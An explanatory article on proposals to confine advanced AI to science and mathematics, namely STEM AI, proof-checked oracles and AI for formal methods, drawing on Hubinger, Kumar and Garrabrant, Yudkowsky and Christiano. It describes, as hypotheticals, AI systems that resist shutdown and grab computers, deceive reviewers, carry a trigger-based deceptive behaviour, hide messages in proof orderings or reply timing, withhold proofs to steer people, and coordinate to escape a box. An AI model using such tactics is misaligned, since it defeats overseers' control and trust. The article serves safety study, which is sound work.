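# STEM AI, theorem-proving oracles and AI for formal methods: proposals to confine advanced AI to science and mathematics

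## The safety problem these proposals address, and the terms they use

STEM AI, the theorem-proving oracle and AI for formal methods are three proposals from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Each would make a very capable system safer by limiting its scope. STEM AI would learn only about science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A theorem-proving oracle would output only mathematical proofs, which a simple program would check. AI for formal methods would use automated provers to build software and control systems with proofs of how they behave. The same two dangers motivate all three proposals.

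### Two dangers

An AI system that acts in the world by running code, moving money or operating machinery can do harm directly, possibly before anyone has looked at what it is doing. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as an upper limit for machines. They warned that a system well beyond that level would have great power to steer the future toward goals that might be flawed.

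The other danger is that a system able only to talk may still cause harm if it understands its listeners well enough to mislead them. Kumar and Garrabrant make this case in the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* with the example of an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its makers first test it on made-up cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure anyone depends on what the system knows. If it knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it has also learned what reviewers tend to approve, it may have used some of its skill to make the design look good.

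Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs a system might offer are good and that every good design passes review. If one in ten bad designs also passes, a design that passes has a 91% chance of being good (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05)). If the system knows enough about the reviewers that eight in ten bad designs pass, the chance drops to 56% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4)), even though the reviewers are just as careful.

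A system without a model of people can still have this problem. If reviewers repeatedly reject flawed designs and repair the system, the flaws that remain will tend to be the ones they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers. They also worry that a small mistake in building a system with a good psychological model of people could make it manipulative, because such a model makes manipulation much easier.

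Confining a system to one domain would remove the means for both kinds of harm. A system that had learned only chemistry and algebra would lack the knowledge to deceive people, and a system with one narrow output could act on the world only through that output. Both restrictions are meant to limit the harm a system with bad goals could do, but neither would improve the goals themselves.

Confining a system has a drawback, because it rules out a common approach in safety research. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers often have a system learn them from what people say, do and approve of.

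### Terms

A *human model* is knowledge that lets an AI system predict what people think, want, approve of or will do. For example, a program has one if it can predict which of two apologies an angry customer will accept.

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. For example, if an engineer asks which of two bridge designs will carry more weight, it prints "the second" and does nothing else. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling such a system and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. It can still affect the world because people may act on its answers.

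Four further terms come from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), which rates each proposal on two kinds of alignment and two kinds of competitiveness.

*Outer alignment* is the question of whether people would like the result if a system actually pursued its training objective. Rewarding a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt is an outer alignment failure, because the robot can satisfy the objective perfectly by covering the camera.

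*Inner alignment* concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. If a robot was rewarded for fetching a red cup, and the cup always stood on the left, it may have learned only to turn left. Hubinger considers the worst case to be a deceptive system, which could actively try to fool the tools people use to inspect it.

*Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. A method that needed a professional mathematician to approve every one of a billion training examples would not be training competitive.

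*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system does what people want advanced AI to do. A safe chess program, for example, is no use to a hospital that wants help with diagnoses. Hubinger considers competitiveness alongside alignment because doing nothing, though also quite safe, would leave the world as exposed to other people's AI systems as before.

### How a machine checks a proof

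Two of the three proposals depend on machine-checked mathematics. Ordinary mathematics papers skip steps that an expert can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. A *proof assistant* is software that checks statements and proofs that people or programs write in it as code. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians.

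Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The words before the colon give the theorem a name. The statement stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes last. In this case the proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which amounts to the claim that both sides come out the same once Lean works them through from the definitions. Lean defines the whole numbers by starting at zero and applying a "next number" operation, S, so that 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). It defines addition by two rules:

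- n + 0 = n
- n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Applying the rule for S twice turns 2 + 2 into S(S(2 + 0)). The rule for zero turns that into S(S(2)), which is 4. The two sides match, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the 4 were a 5, the two sides would be different numbers and Lean would reject the line. Lean also rejects a true theorem if its proof has a gap, so a rejection does not show that a statement is false.

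Lean checks proofs with its *kernel*, which its reference manual describes as minimal, with no other function. Much larger tools, called tactics, help people find proofs. A tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes, and can contain mistakes, because the kernel still has to check whatever it produces. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the code that finds a proof therefore does not need to be trusted.

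This attracts people who worry about AI. If a very capable system of doubtful motives replaced the tactic, the kernel would apply the same test to its proofs as to anyone else's. The kernel can contain bugs, though, and it does not check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean's guidance on validating proofs lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for extra precautions.

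### Finding and checking

The proposals rely on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but is mechanical to check once someone has written it out formally. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, went unproved for more than 350 years.

*The P Versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) states this difference in general form. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if an algorithm can settle it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that an algorithm can check within such a limit. An example is whether 8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Finding the divisor 83 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

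The question "does this statement have a formal proof of at most *n* symbols?" has the same form, with the proof as the certificate. A checker can verify one candidate in a manageable number of steps, but a blind search may have to try every possible string. Even with only two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length *n*, which at *n* = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

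Nobody has proved that a fast general method of search is impossible. Cook points out that if P equaled NP, and somebody found a practical algorithm to show it, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but that belief concerns problems in general, and clever search may still do far better than blind search on the theorems people care about.

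Mechanical checking matters more as provers improve. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 human work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its systems had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In both cases the mathematics was already known, and the work was in translating it into a form a computer could check. No human referee could read 13 million lines carefully, so confidence in the result has to come from the checker.

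### Three ways to confine a system

STEM AI, a term Hubinger coined, limits what the system knows. Developers would train it purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained model, to make sure it was modelling nothing else. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people. It could still give complex answers, such as how a protein folds or how to build something at the molecular scale, and people would read them and decide what to make. Hubinger's own assessment of the idea was mixed.

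The theorem-proving oracle restricts a system's output rather than its knowledge. People choose a statement in advance and write it formally. A sealed system then looks for a proof and passes its attempt to a checker. The strictest version comes from a fictional dialogue in which one speaker keeps adding restrictions until the other agrees that the arrangement might work. In that version, the checker sends out a single digit, 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and thermite then destroys it. Nobody reads the proof, so the system has no text with which to persuade anyone. People learn only whether the system supplied a valid proof, so a 0 does not show that no proof exists.

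AI for formal methods restricts what the AI produces. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for showing that hardware or software behaves as it should. According to Lean's official tutorial, there is no sharp line between this work and ordinary mathematics, because once a system has been described in mathematical terms, showing that it is correct is a form of theorem proving. A *formal specification* describes what the system must or must not do, for example that two traffic lights at a crossing must never show green together. An AI system would write the software along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker would verify the proof before anyone ran the software.

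When the product controls something physical, the proof also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of approaches that combine a specification, a world model and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee covers only what the specification includes. For example, two traffic lights that always stay red satisfy a rule that they must never both be green.

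The proposals therefore put the burden of trust in different places.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who acts on the output | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM AI | Training data, with inspection of what the system thinks about | Scientists and engineers who read the answers | That the data teach little about people, and that inspection would reveal a system straying outside its domain |
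| Theorem-proving oracle | Output | A mechanical checker, then whoever uses the fact that a statement has a proof | The checker, the seal and the choice of statements |
| AI for formal methods | The artefact produced | Whoever deploys the software or controller, which then acts by itself | The checker, the specification and, for physical systems, the world model |

Supporters and critics part over four questions:

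1. Can a system become good at science without learning about people?
2. Can overseers keep such a system inside its domain?
3. How much follows from a checked proof, and what does it leave open?
4. Would a confined system be useful enough to matter?

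## STEM AI: training a system only on science, engineering and mathematics

STEM AI limits what a system learns and, most importantly, keeps it from learning about people. Kumar and Garrabrant published the argument for this in February 2019, before the name STEM AI existed. Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. Most practical safety research at the time relied on models of humans, and they wanted more work on systems that could do without them.

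### Looking good and being good

Kumar and Garrabrant begin with the difference between what people want, meaning what they would choose on reflection, and how they judge whether they have got it. Their judgement is a stand-in for what they want, made with limited time and information, and a human model captures only the judgement. For example, a program that predicts whether someone will say yes or no to a proposed outcome has learned what that person approves of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it.

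In the transit example, people want a network that carries passengers well, but reviewers can judge only the drawings, figures and arguments. Suppose, for illustration, that the system considers many candidate designs. Each has a true quality and an error, which is the amount by which reviewers overrate or underrate it. Both vary independently along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reviewers see the sum of the two. A system that knows only about transport picks the design with the highest quality. A system that also knows the reviewers, and aims for their approval, picks the one with the highest sum. The average results are:

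| Candidates | The system picks by | True quality of its pick | Score reviewers give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Quality | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Appearance | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | Quality | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | Appearance | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Reviewers give the higher score to the worse design, and they overrate it more as the search widens. The design picked by appearance is still far better than an average one. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise think such a system's designs would be good in many ways and merely suited to approval in others. But reviewers can no longer tell from a high score how much of each they are getting. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam score, which is a fairly good measure of knowledge if the student studied the subject but mostly measures the ability to pass exams if the student studied past papers.

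They say the reviewers have lost an independent audit, and they express this through mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose a reviewer has time to check either the budget or the crowding figures, and is equally likely to choose either. If a system hides a flaw in one of them without knowing the reviewer's habits, the reviewer will catch it half the time. If the system knows which one this reviewer checks, which is a single bit of information, it can hide the flaw in the other and the reviewer will never catch it.

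Kumar and Garrabrant consider the pressure from reviewers' own repairs weaker than that from a search inside the system, partly because repairs happen less often. A team might repair its system a few dozen times, while a search could compare millions of designs.

### Bugs, simulated people and unexpected agents

A team with a sound theory of how to build a safe system can still make mistakes and end up with a slightly different one. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore consider all the systems close to the intended design. They expect a faulty system to be more dangerous if it knows a lot about human preferences.

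One reason is that the team may encode values wrongly, so that a system meant for a limited task pursues some goal without limit. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, the mistake is a reversed sign. A puzzle-solving system would then avoid solving puzzles, whereas a system meant to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them.

Proponents also favor STEM-only training because they worry about manipulation, including by a faulty system that breaks into supposedly secure computers or hides its activity. With a model of human psychology, such a system could infer what people will overlook and how they will react.

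Kumar and Garrabrant's third worry is that if a system accurately represents people's values and cares about satisfying them, a hostile actor can control it by threatening those values, much as a kidnapper controls a parent by threatening their child. An extortionist would have less leverage over a system that cared only about theorems.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue only that, whatever the risk of catastrophe from bugs, the very worst outcomes are more likely if the system has learned about people. A system with no model of humans could still do enormous harm if it pursued puzzles without limit, for example by taking over every computer it could reach.

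Their two remaining arguments concern what might arise inside the system. The first is that a system that models people in enough detail might be running something that can feel pain or pleasure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". The second is that the system might produce an unexpected agent. People make plans and pursue goals, so a system that tries to predict them may search through possible planners for one that behaves the same way, and end up running a planner with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling raises this risk only slightly. They add that these two arguments depend more than the earlier ones on the claim that modelling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

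They did not consider their case decisive. They concluded that developers should decide early whether to model people, because a system should do it either very well or not at all. For developers who choose not to, they suggested training in virtual environments, which should teach a system much less about people than human text and video would. They also wanted safety methods that need no human model, such as better containment and ways to measure a system's side effects.

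They acknowledged that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the person who set it. Explicit objectives also tend to leave out things people care about, and a system with a human model can fill some of those gaps by inferring what its users meant. If the system has no human model, people would have to turn each useful task into a precise problem themselves, or get help from other systems that also lack human models. It is easier to see how to do this for proving a theorem than for planning a city's transport.

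### Hubinger's sketch

Hubinger, who was also at MIRI, described STEM AI in a blog post in May 2020 and published the post as a paper that December. STEM AI is one of the 11 proposals he compares, and it takes up about two pages. He cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the fuller case against human models, and he warns that all 11 descriptions are his own versions of the proposals. He assesses the idea but does not choose a training set, design a model or describe an experiment, so anyone building the system would have to make most of the decisions themselves.

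He presents STEM AI as a relative of *microscope AI*, a proposal in which developers train a model to predict some body of data, then study its internals to learn what it has discovered. People then make the decisions. Microscope AI is meant to avoid the dangers of building agents, while STEM AI is meant to avoid the dangers of modelling humans. People could also ask a STEM AI questions directly.

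Developers would need transparency tools as well as restricted data, because good behaviour in training does not show what a system is thinking about. Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example, credited to the safety researcher Paul Christiano, that needs only arithmetic. A deceptive system could behave well until its input contained the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published. Its trainers could not test for this without factoring the number, but someone might publish the factors after the system was in use. Behavioural tests would miss such a system, so developers would have to detect it by inspection.

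### A system that would be dangerous if training worked perfectly

Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails at outer alignment because, in the limit of ideal training, the best STEM AIs would probably be malign. They would have convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal. For example, a system trying to solve as many equations as possible would solve more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It would therefore have reason to take the computers and resist being switched off, although its objective concerns only equations.

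This verdict applies to a perfectly trained model, which no real training run produces. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, questioned the standard in a comment under the post, arguing that optimal behaviour can be strange in ways that may not matter in practice. For almost any loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, the optimal behaviour is arguably to tamper with the score. Hubinger confirmed to another commenter that he was using outer alignment to mean alignment "at optimum".

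On either view, the safety of STEM AI depends on what training produces in practice, which is the question of inner alignment. For STEM AI, though, a system that pursued its training objective as far as it could would be dangerous. Hubinger hopes that the system will never consider anything outside its sandbox, the closed set of subjects it works on, and so will never arrive at the harmful strategies.

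### Models that create other models

Hubinger points out that the sandbox is not enough, because a system that reasons only about permitted subjects could still create another model that reasons about forbidden ones.

Suppose engineers ask a STEM AI for a program to run the ventilation in an office building. The system considers only airflow, temperature and energy. It generates a million candidate programs, tests each on past sensor readings and keeps the one that wastes the least energy. That program does well because it has learned when people arrive and leave and which days they work from home. The STEM AI never thought about people, and an inspector who looked inside it would find nothing wrong, but the program the engineers install contains a crude human model.

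Hubinger had discussed the general problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where he called it "forwarding" a safety guarantee. Developers may have strong evidence that a system is not deceiving them, but if the system then runs its own learning process and selects a policy, that evidence may not apply to the policy. A deceptive system could make the problem worse by running the learning process in a way that favours policies aligned with itself.

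He says this is a problem for every approach to inner alignment but is particularly pernicious for STEM AI. This is probably because the safety of STEM AI depends so heavily on limiting its subject matter, and a system that stays within its subject can still write programs that go outside it.

### Two possible remedies

Both of Hubinger's remedies concern *mesa-optimisers*, which he described in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) as models that themselves carry out optimisation. "Mesa" is Greek for below, the opposite of "meta". Training is a search for a good model, and sometimes the model it finds also carries out a search of its own. The model's objective in that search may differ from the one its developers used in training.

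One remedy, borrowed from microscope AI, is to prevent learned optimisers altogether. Developers would inspect the model for any sign that it was searching for ways to reach a goal, and stop if they found one. If this worked, it would rule out the kind of search that produced the ventilation program. In his discussion of microscope AI, Hubinger doubts that anyone can cleanly separate modelling from optimising, because a model that can answer questions about the best action must in some way work out what is best. This difficulty seems worse for STEM AI, because designing the lightest bridge that will carry 40 tonnes means finding an optimum, and proving a theorem usually involves searching for a proof. A STEM AI that never optimised might be unable to do much of its job. The inspection would also have to catch an optimiser before it became deceptive and began to hide.

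The other remedy is to allow learned optimisers but make all of them *myopic*. A myopic system chooses its output by a fixed standard and gives no weight to the output's consequences. A myopic prover would write the next line of a proof because it follows from the lines above, whereas a non-myopic prover might write a misleading line because that would get it more computing time next week. The dangerous kind of deception involves behaving well now to gain something later, so a myopic system should never conclude that deceiving is a good strategy.

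Developers would still have to confirm that a system was myopic. A commenter asked whether myopia was a well-defined mathematical property that a program could check, or whether verifying it would require human judgement. Hubinger answered that nobody really knew. He guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but thought that a firm answer would require better transparency tools and definitions.

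He hoped that the absence of human models would make either remedy easier, because modelling an agent like a human makes a system more likely to become agentic itself. This is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about unexpected agents, which they thought added only a small risk. If they are right, excluding human models would do little to stop optimisers from forming, but it could still help developers find them. Hubinger thinks it is very hard to build transparency tools that a deceptive model cannot trick, and a model that knows little about its inspectors should be worse at tricking them.

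### Cost and usefulness

Hubinger was unsure how much a STEM AI would cost to train, which he thought would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. In 2020, he cited three papers as evidence of recent progress in theorem proving and protein folding. A 2018 paper applied machine learning to intuitionistic propositional logic, a simple system of logic that cannot express "for all" or "there exists". A 2019 paper described an environment for training provers on richer mathematics. The third, published in *Nature* in 2020, used deep learning to predict the structures of proteins. He considered this progress significant, but did not know whether the methods would scale to difficult problems as well as language models were scaling on language tasks.

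Theorem proving has since advanced greatly, as the 2026 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. This strengthens the case for STEM AI only if a prover can become this capable without learning about people.

Hubinger saw performance competitiveness as one of the proposal's biggest weaknesses, because a system that can do only science and engineering cannot do most of what people want from advanced AI. For example, he ruled out using it to help align other AI systems. But he thought that cures for major illnesses, or advances in nanotechnology, might be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI could offer.

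### Reception and the argument over myopia

Shah's summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* described a system that works in a sandbox, is very good at science and engineering, and knows little about humans. He wrote that, intuitively, such a system would be very unlikely to deceive anyone and would probably be incapable of it. Hubinger made the weaker claim that it would be much less able to trick people. Shah briefly summarized all 11 proposals and said that he left out Hubinger's analysis of them, which includes both the malign limit and the models that create other models.

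Other readers were less enthusiastic. One commenter under Hubinger's post graded every proposal on how much power it would give its owners and how far he would trust it in unfamiliar situations. He gave STEM AI "Low" for power and "Medium" for trust. Microscope AI scored lower on power and higher on trust, and no other proposal did either. Another commenter conjectured that a system good at valuable science would have to model humans, which would defeat the proposal's purpose.

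Hubinger later used STEM AI as an example of a "narrow agent", highly capable in a single domain and thinking little or not at all about others. He went on to develop the myopia part of the sketch, though for AI systems in general. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, posted as evhub in November 2021, he wrote that he now considered several problems with myopia, including the risk that a myopic system creates agents that are not myopic, "really not that hard to solve". As proof of concept he cited LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent assumes that its actions cannot influence other agents. He did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because the rule has to define what counts as an agent, which makes it less natural than he would like.

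Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that the work itself requires reasoning about the future. For example, a nanosystem, a machine built at the molecular scale, must have particular effects on the world hours or days after someone builds it, so whatever designs it must have reasoned about those effects. In his view, this is true even if the parts doing the reasoning are myopic, just as a computer can plan ahead although its individual transistors cannot. The objection applies directly to STEM AI because Hubinger had suggested using it for nanotechnology.

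Hubinger agreed that the design must have distant effects and that the system must reason about them, but he distinguished this from caring about them. He argued that a myopic system could think at length about next week to produce the output that best meets its standard today, and would have no incentive to deceive anyone about it. Another participant, johnswentworth, traced the disagreement to the claim that a myopic system cannot solve a problem that inherently involves long time horizons. Yudkowsky appeared to accept this claim, and Hubinger said he rejected it.

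Much then depends on the standard. Hubinger's main example was a system that imitates HCH, an imaginary tree of people in which each person can consult others further down. He conceded that a system would copy any deception in what it imitated, so what it imitates must be honest. He also thought that imitating HCH would probably not make a system capable enough. STEM AI has a more basic problem with this example, because a system that imitates people has to model them, which STEM AI is meant to avoid. STEM AI would need a standard that doesn't come from human judgement, and in mathematics a proof checker can supply one.

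## The theorem-proving oracle: accepting nothing but checked proofs

Besides supplying a standard for training, a proof checker can be placed between people and an AI system, so that they learn only whether a proof passed. The strictest version of the oracle comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on Arbital, a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI safety. Yudkowsky arrives at this arrangement by having Alice propose restrictions while Bob looks for ways around them. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

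### From answering questions to a single digit

Alice starts with an ordinary oracle, which cannot act directly. Bob replies that the oracle is only as safe as its goals. It is hard to ensure that a system's only goal is to answer questions, and if its makers fail, it may develop other goals.

Alice therefore stops relying on the system's goals and restricts its hardware. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and only a radio link to send its answers. If the system turned hostile, it would have no equipment to act with. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on how electrons move through the computer's transistors, and a system much smarter than its makers might exploit this in a way they cannot foresee.

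Alice next proposes running the system inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about the simulations or the hardware. It would then struggle to work out how its actions affected the radio waves. Bob replies that it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers.

Alice decides not to tell the AI about humans, which is also the main idea of STEM AI. Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. For example, comments and variable names would show it some of the language and habits of the people who wrote them.

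Alice then cuts the answer to a few bits. Three bits can encode only eight messages, which is too few to make an argument or a threat. Bob objects that the system could still send information by choosing when to reply. If it could reply at any second in a ten-minute window, the choice among 600 moments would add about nine bits, so Alice fixes the time of the reply.

Bob asks what anyone could do with so little output. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. The answer takes one bit, but nobody can check it, and a system with bad goals could choose the policy more likely to put a hostile AI in power later. Alice doubts that the system could coordinate with AIs that do not exist yet, and Bob insists that it could. One bit is probably too little to manipulate the person reading it, but acting on it could still be dangerous.

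Alice's last proposal is the strict version of the oracle, in which the system submits ZF proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, and the verifier outputs only a 0 or a 1. The digit is now the result of a mechanical check, so nobody has to rely on the system's opinion. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but calls it useless. His agreement applies to the seal and the fixed timing as well as the verifier, because a system that could break out would not need to submit proofs.

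### What a 1 proves and what a 0 leaves open

Let S be the statement people have chosen and p the text the system submits. The checker computes a function V(S, p), which is 1 if p is a valid proof of S in ZF and 0 otherwise. The guarantee is:

If V(S, p) = 1, then S has a proof in ZF.

If a statement S has no proof, the checker returns 0 for every candidate proof p, whatever the goals or intelligence of the system that wrote it. So as long as the axioms are sound, an untrustworthy prover cannot get a false statement accepted. This guarantee also depends on the checker having no bugs and the statement being translated correctly.

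*Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling advanced AI through mathematical proof, relies on the same guarantee. The checker can also be short enough for one person to read. According to the talk *Provably Safe AI*, 350 lines of Python are enough to check proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics.

The guarantee works in only one direction. A 0 may mean that no proof exists, that the system failed to find one, or that it found one and submitted nonsense instead.

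Elementary counting shows how much room this leaves. Suppose, for illustration, that people ask about 20 statements at once, that 12 of them are provable, and that the system has found all 12 proofs. The other eight will return 0 whatever it does. For each of the 12, it can choose whether to submit the proof, so it can choose among 2¹² = 4,096 patterns of results. That choice can carry 12 bits. People can reduce it by asking fewer questions, or by asking them in an order they have fixed in advance and stopping at the first 0:

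| What people ask | Results the system can choose among |
|---|---|
| All 20 statements, with every result released | 4,096 |
| The 20 in a fixed order, stopping at the first 0 | At most 13 |
| One provable statement | 2 |
| One unprovable statement | 1 |

How people respond to a 0 also matters. If they take it as a sign that the statement is false and abandon research that depends on the statement, the system can end any of 12 sound lines of research. If they commit in advance to treating a 0 as no information, they will carry on as though they had never asked. The system can still choose among 4,096 patterns, but the worst it can do is withhold proofs of some true theorems.

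Even so, the system can steer people's decisions by choosing which proofs to withhold. Suppose two of the 12 statements are that bridge design A and bridge design B each meet the written safety rules. The rules don't cover metal fatigue, and design B will crack after ten years. The system can get B built by giving a valid proof for B and withholding the proof for A. If people had asked only about A, the system could still have withheld that proof, but it could not have recommended B.

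Asking one question at a time does not solve the problem if each result determines the next question. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar oracle and treats withheld answers as a potentially fatal obstacle. A system could withhold certain answers to change which questions people ask, guiding them step by step towards an unsafe plan.

The post suggests two defences. People could settle their whole strategy in advance, including what to ask after each result, but they may be unable to plan that far ahead for the problems that matter most. They could also run different systems on problems of varying difficulty and look for suspicious failures. This depends on estimating how hard each problem is, and the estimate may be badly wrong for an unsolved problem.

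### Recovering a proof one bit at a time

Paul Christiano had described much of this design in 2010. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he suggested asking a sealed system to solve a problem with a single, verifiably correct solution, and looking at its answer only if it passed the check. He warned that if a problem had several solutions, the system could influence people by choosing among them.

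That December, posting as paulfchristiano (2010), he applied the idea to proofs in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He imagined a brilliant genie that wants to destroy civilisation and can speak only through a filter. Letting people read its proofs would be dangerous, because a valid proof can contain a hidden message. For example, if a proof uses ten lemmas that do not depend on each other, the genie can list them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. The checker would accept any of these orders, and there are enough of them to encode any four-letter word.

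Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether the genie has submitted a valid proof. It accepts submissions for, say, ten minutes and always reports exactly when the time is up. Christiano then showed that people could use these one-bit reports to reconstruct a whole proof.

Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the shortest proofs of some theorem are 0110 and 1011. People ask one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until the filter reports success at length 4. A request for a proof of length 4 that begins with 0 then succeeds. A request for one beginning with 00 fails, so the proof must begin with 01. A request for 010 also fails, which leaves 011, and a request for 0110 succeeds. People now have a complete proof without reading anything a genie wrote. This takes about two questions per bit of the proof, but Christiano estimated that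 a more efficient method could recover a proof of length a trillion in about 80 questions.

The method relies on every genie submitting a proof whenever it can. If the genie that is asked for a proof beginning with 0 withholds it, the search leads to 1011 instead. If the genies all withhold their proofs of length 4, the search moves on to longer proofs, which have more room for hidden messages. People cannot detect the withholding from the filter's reports.

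Christiano hoped to use rewards to keep the genies from withholding proofs. Each genie would care above all about its own reward, which it would receive only if the filter accepted its proof, so a genie that withheld a proof would give up what it cared about most. In practice, he imagined an AI that wanted someone to press its reward button before its punishment button. He thought such an AI would be much easier to build than one that shared human values.

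Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the genies might cooperate without any contact if each could predict that the others were in the same position and would reason the same way. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested that they could all separately settle on the alphabetically first proof containing a harmful message. The commenter jimrandomh thought cooperation was impossible under Christiano's assumptions but doubted those assumptions, because a genie that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment.

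Christiano at first maintained that a genie would gain nothing by cooperating. About two years later, after the commenter Wei Dai raised another argument about cooperation, Christiano conceded, "This scheme doesn't work." The genies still could not get an invalid proof accepted, but people could no longer assume that the proof they recovered was the one an honest search would have found.

A 0 comes with no evidence. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* tries to fix this with interactive proofs, in which a checker asks the prover random questions. In a simple example, a person who cannot see colour wants to know whether two balls that look identical to him really differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, and asks someone who claims to see a difference whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly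 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Complexity theorists have proved that exchanges of this general kind can settle any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One such problem is whether a theorem has no proof shorter than a given length. The system would then have to justify a no as well as a yes, and people could ask for the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short, so that only one answer is acceptable. The system could still refuse to complete the exchange. The post also leaves open how much extra computation the prover would need, and the amount might make the method impractical.

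### Letting the system choose the theorem

After Bob calls the design useless, Alice suggests that the system could propose theorems as well as prove them. For example, it could show people the form of a "tiling agent", a term MIRI researchers use for an AI that can build successors with the same goals as itself. Bob objects that a system allowed to outline a framework for AI might smuggle in "some deadly trick of decision theory", the study of how an agent should choose. He mentions three kinds of trick:

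- Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an absurdly large promise or threat to an agent that multiplies the stakes by the probability. If a stranger claims that $100 will save 10²⁰ lives, and the agent thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that this is true, the expected benefit is 100,000 lives, and it pays.
- Probable environment hacking, in which an outsider manipulates an agent's beliefs about which world it is in. For example, the outsider might run so many simulations of the agent that it concludes it is probably inside one, and acts to please whoever controls the simulation.
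- Blackmail, which works on any agent whose decision rule tells it to give in to threats.

A proof checker would not catch any of these. Suppose the system proposes a decision rule and proves that an agent following it will always choose the option with the highest expected value. The proof could be valid and the agent would still pay Pascal's mugger, because the theorem does not rule this out. People would have to know about the trick already to ask for a theorem that excluded it.

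Letting the system choose what to prove also lets it convey much more information. If the statement is fixed in advance, the system can choose between at most two results. If it can propose any of a million frameworks, each with a valid proof, its choice carries about 20 bits, and the checker would accept any of them. People would then read the chosen framework and might build an AI from it, so a hidden flaw could end up in a much less restricted system. In Bob's words, the system would have "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

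### Other ways to limit an answerer

Many useful questions can't be answered with a proof. For example, no checker can confirm in advance how much a company will earn next year. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs that could answer such questions. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that being released would give it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would always give such an answer.

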